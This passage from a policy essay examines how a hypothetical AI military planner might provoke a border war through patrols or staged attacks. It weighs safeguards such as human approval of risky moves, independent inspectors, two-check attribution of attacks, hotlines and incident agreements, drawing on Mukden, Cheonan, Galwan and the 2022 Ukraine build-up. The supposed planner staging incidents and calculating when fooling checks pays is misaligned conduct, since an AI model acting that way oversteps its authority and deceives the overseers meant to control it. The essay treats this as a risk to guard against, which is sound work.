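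In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp explained that the Pentagon is focusing its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work rather than on nuclear weapons. A provocation would begin in planning or operations.

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a research paper on the Brazilian armed forces, has wording that would suit the valley better. It proposes that every recommendation that could affect "operational or weapon systems" go through a human, with a justification that the human can trace to its sources. This wording presumably covers patrols and exercises, but it might not cover a letter, so officials would have to add messages explicitly.

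#### What the approver needs

An officer who spends ten minutes on each of forty moves a day will need nearly seven hours. Few will keep that up, so it makes sense to let routine moves through and have the officer review only the exceptions. For each exception, the officer should see the forecast probability of attack with and without the move, and the safest alternative that would achieve the same purpose.

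None of these safeguards helps when the humans want the provocation. People ordered the drone flights over Pyongyang, and others planned the explosion at Mukden. Requiring approval from someone outside the chain of command, such as a foreign ministry official or a legislative committee, would make a plot harder. This check would fail if the outsider were part of the plot, as General Tatekawa was at Mukden.

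An AI planner offers one protection that a loyal staff doesn't. Officials could require it to send a copy of every high-risk order to an inspector whom the commander can't dismiss. To hide an order from the inspector, a president who wanted a war would have to change the software or plan without it, and either would leave evidence.

### Confirming who fired first

A no-first-use rule also needs protection against false reports of attack. Officials could let soldiers under fire shoot back at once, since they can't wait for an inquiry, but withhold any larger response until people outside the planner's command have confirmed the attack from data that the planner cannot edit.

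Two independent checks protect better against a staged attack than one. The valley planner did better by staging an attack than by waiting only if its chance of success was above 31%. If it could fool each check half the time, it would fool both only 25% of the time, so waiting would be better. The second check also makes it harder to respond to a real attack. If each check confirms a real attack 90% of the time, both will confirm it only 81% of the time.

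Carefully establishing who carried out an attack takes time. The South Korean corvette Cheonan sank on 26 March 2010, killing 46 sailors. South Korea brought in experts from Australia, Britain, Sweden and the United States, and the team announced on 20 May that a North Korean torpedo had sunk the ship. North Korea denied it, and China never endorsed the finding. South Korea cut off most trade but did not strike back. The eight-week investigation probably helped keep the peace, although a government fighting off an invasion couldn't have waited that long.

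Independent investigators would attribute an attack to the adversary even if it was provoked, so they should also report what the planner's side did in the month before it. Officials should read that part of the report before they authorize any further force.

### Hotlines and incident agreements

Two governments can make a provocation less likely to work by agreeing in advance on a way to explain alarming moves to each other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship Liberty off Egypt, and American carriers launched aircraft towards the ship. President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to help the Liberty, not to join the war.

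A hotline is useful only if both sides want to use it. The valley planner ignores letters and would ignore calls too, so the hotline should connect to its superiors. The callers also have to trust what they hear. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) warns that AI-generated disinformation could damage the information that governments rely on to calm a crisis, but adds that AI could also improve early warning.

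At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi called for open channels and early consultation to avoid miscalculation, according to Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit*. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that China, Russia and the United States promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but set no date.

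Incident agreements go further by restricting the moves themselves. After years of near misses between their warships, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It required ships to keep clear of each other and banned crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, or shining searchlights at a ship's bridge. Each side had to give notice of dangerous exercises, and naval officers from both sides were to meet every year to review complaints. A captain who aimed his guns at the other side's ships broke the agreement whatever his intent, so nobody had to prove that he meant to start a war.

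The agreement covered the high seas, which left room for dispute closer to land. In February 1988 two American warships asserted a right of passage by sailing through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed. Soviet ships deliberately bumped them, but nobody fired.

China and India have an agreement for a place much like the valley. In 1996 they agreed not to open fire within two kilometres of the line that separates their forces in the Himalayas, to avoid exercises there of more than about 15,000 troops, and to give notice of those above about 5,000. In June 2020 their soldiers fought in the Galwan Valley with stones and clubs, which the ban on firing didn't cover. Twenty Indians died, and China acknowledged four deaths. The ban did not prevent the clash, but it may have prevented something much worse, since no one used a gun and no war followed. The two governments also disagree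 about where the line runs, so each can believe that its patrols are on its own side.

### What the target can do

The target of a provocation has some control over whether it succeeds. Gurantz calls denying an opponent a pretext for war "counterjustification" and examines the three-part American effort to do this before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In the preceding months, Russia gathered as many as 190,000 troops around Ukraine, denied planning an invasion, accused Ukraine of genocide, and tried to provoke or stage incidents.

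The most unusual safeguard was publishing intelligence. On 3 December 2021 US officials announced that Russia was planning an offensive with 175,000 troops and released satellite photographs of the build-up. In January 2022 they accused Russia of sending saboteurs into eastern Ukraine to stage an incident, and on 2 February they revealed a Russian plan to film a fake Ukrainian attack. Describing a plot before it happens, or "pre-bunking" it, is more convincing than denying the supposed attack afterwards, because a correct prediction is evidence that somebody planned the incident.

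Military restraint made it harder for Russia to portray itself as the victim. President Biden ruled out sending troops to Ukraine on 8 December. The United States sent only 3,000 extra soldiers to Eastern Europe before the invasion and timed its arms deliveries to follow Russian moves. American officials asked Ukraine to hold back along the border, and Ukrainian troops had orders not to return fire unless they absolutely had to. Officials also worried that detailed intelligence might enable Ukraine to strike first.

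The United States also kept negotiating. Russia's draft treaties of 17 December would have barred NATO from admitting new members and required it to withdraw forces from its eastern members. Gurantz thinks Russia probably meant them to fail so that it could blame the West. The United States offered talks on missiles and military exercises instead of simply refusing, and appealed to principles that Russia had accepted in earlier agreements.

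#### Did it work?

It did not stop the invasion. Gurantz judges it by whether Russia's excuses persuaded anyone, and his best evidence comes from opponents of American aid to Ukraine. The political scientist John Mearsheimer and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson blame the West for the wider conflict but acknowledge that Vladimir Putin started the war. Governments as far apart as Ghana and Singapore called the invasion unprovoked or unjustified.

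He is cautious about crediting the strategy, because a full-scale invasion might have produced the same reaction without it, and many countries outside the West kept normal relations with Russia. Russia's stories were also clumsy, and anyone could check the build-up on commercial satellite images.

Each part of the strategy carries a risk:

- Restraint can weaken deterrence and leave the target exposed. Critics would have blamed American caution if Ukraine's army had collapsed, and nobody knows whether a stronger response would have prevented the war.
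- Negotiating with an aggressor can turn into appeasement or divide allies. Some Eastern European governments thought that France's president, Emmanuel Macron, was too willing to make concessions.
- Publishing intelligence can expose its sources, and a mistake damages the government's credibility. The warnings also hurt Ukraine's economy, and President Zelensky asked Washington to tone them down. Future aggressors will probably hide their plots better or wait for a real accident to exploit.

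Exposure was effective against Russia because Russia was mostly inventing attacks. The valley planner works in the open, so the other government has no secret plot to reveal. It can instead publish a dated map of the patrols, with copies of its unanswered letters, and send both to the planner's superiors.

Restraint would help the other government more. At the original payoffs, provoking stops being worthwhile if the patrols raise the chance of a shot to less than about 12%, instead of 40%. The other government could keep the chance that low by replacing tired sentries more often, moving the post back a few hundred metres, and requiring an officer's order before anyone fires. But it can't keep moving the post back without giving up ground. It also has to ask its soldiers to hold their fire while armed men approach in the dark, and one of those patrols might be a real attack.
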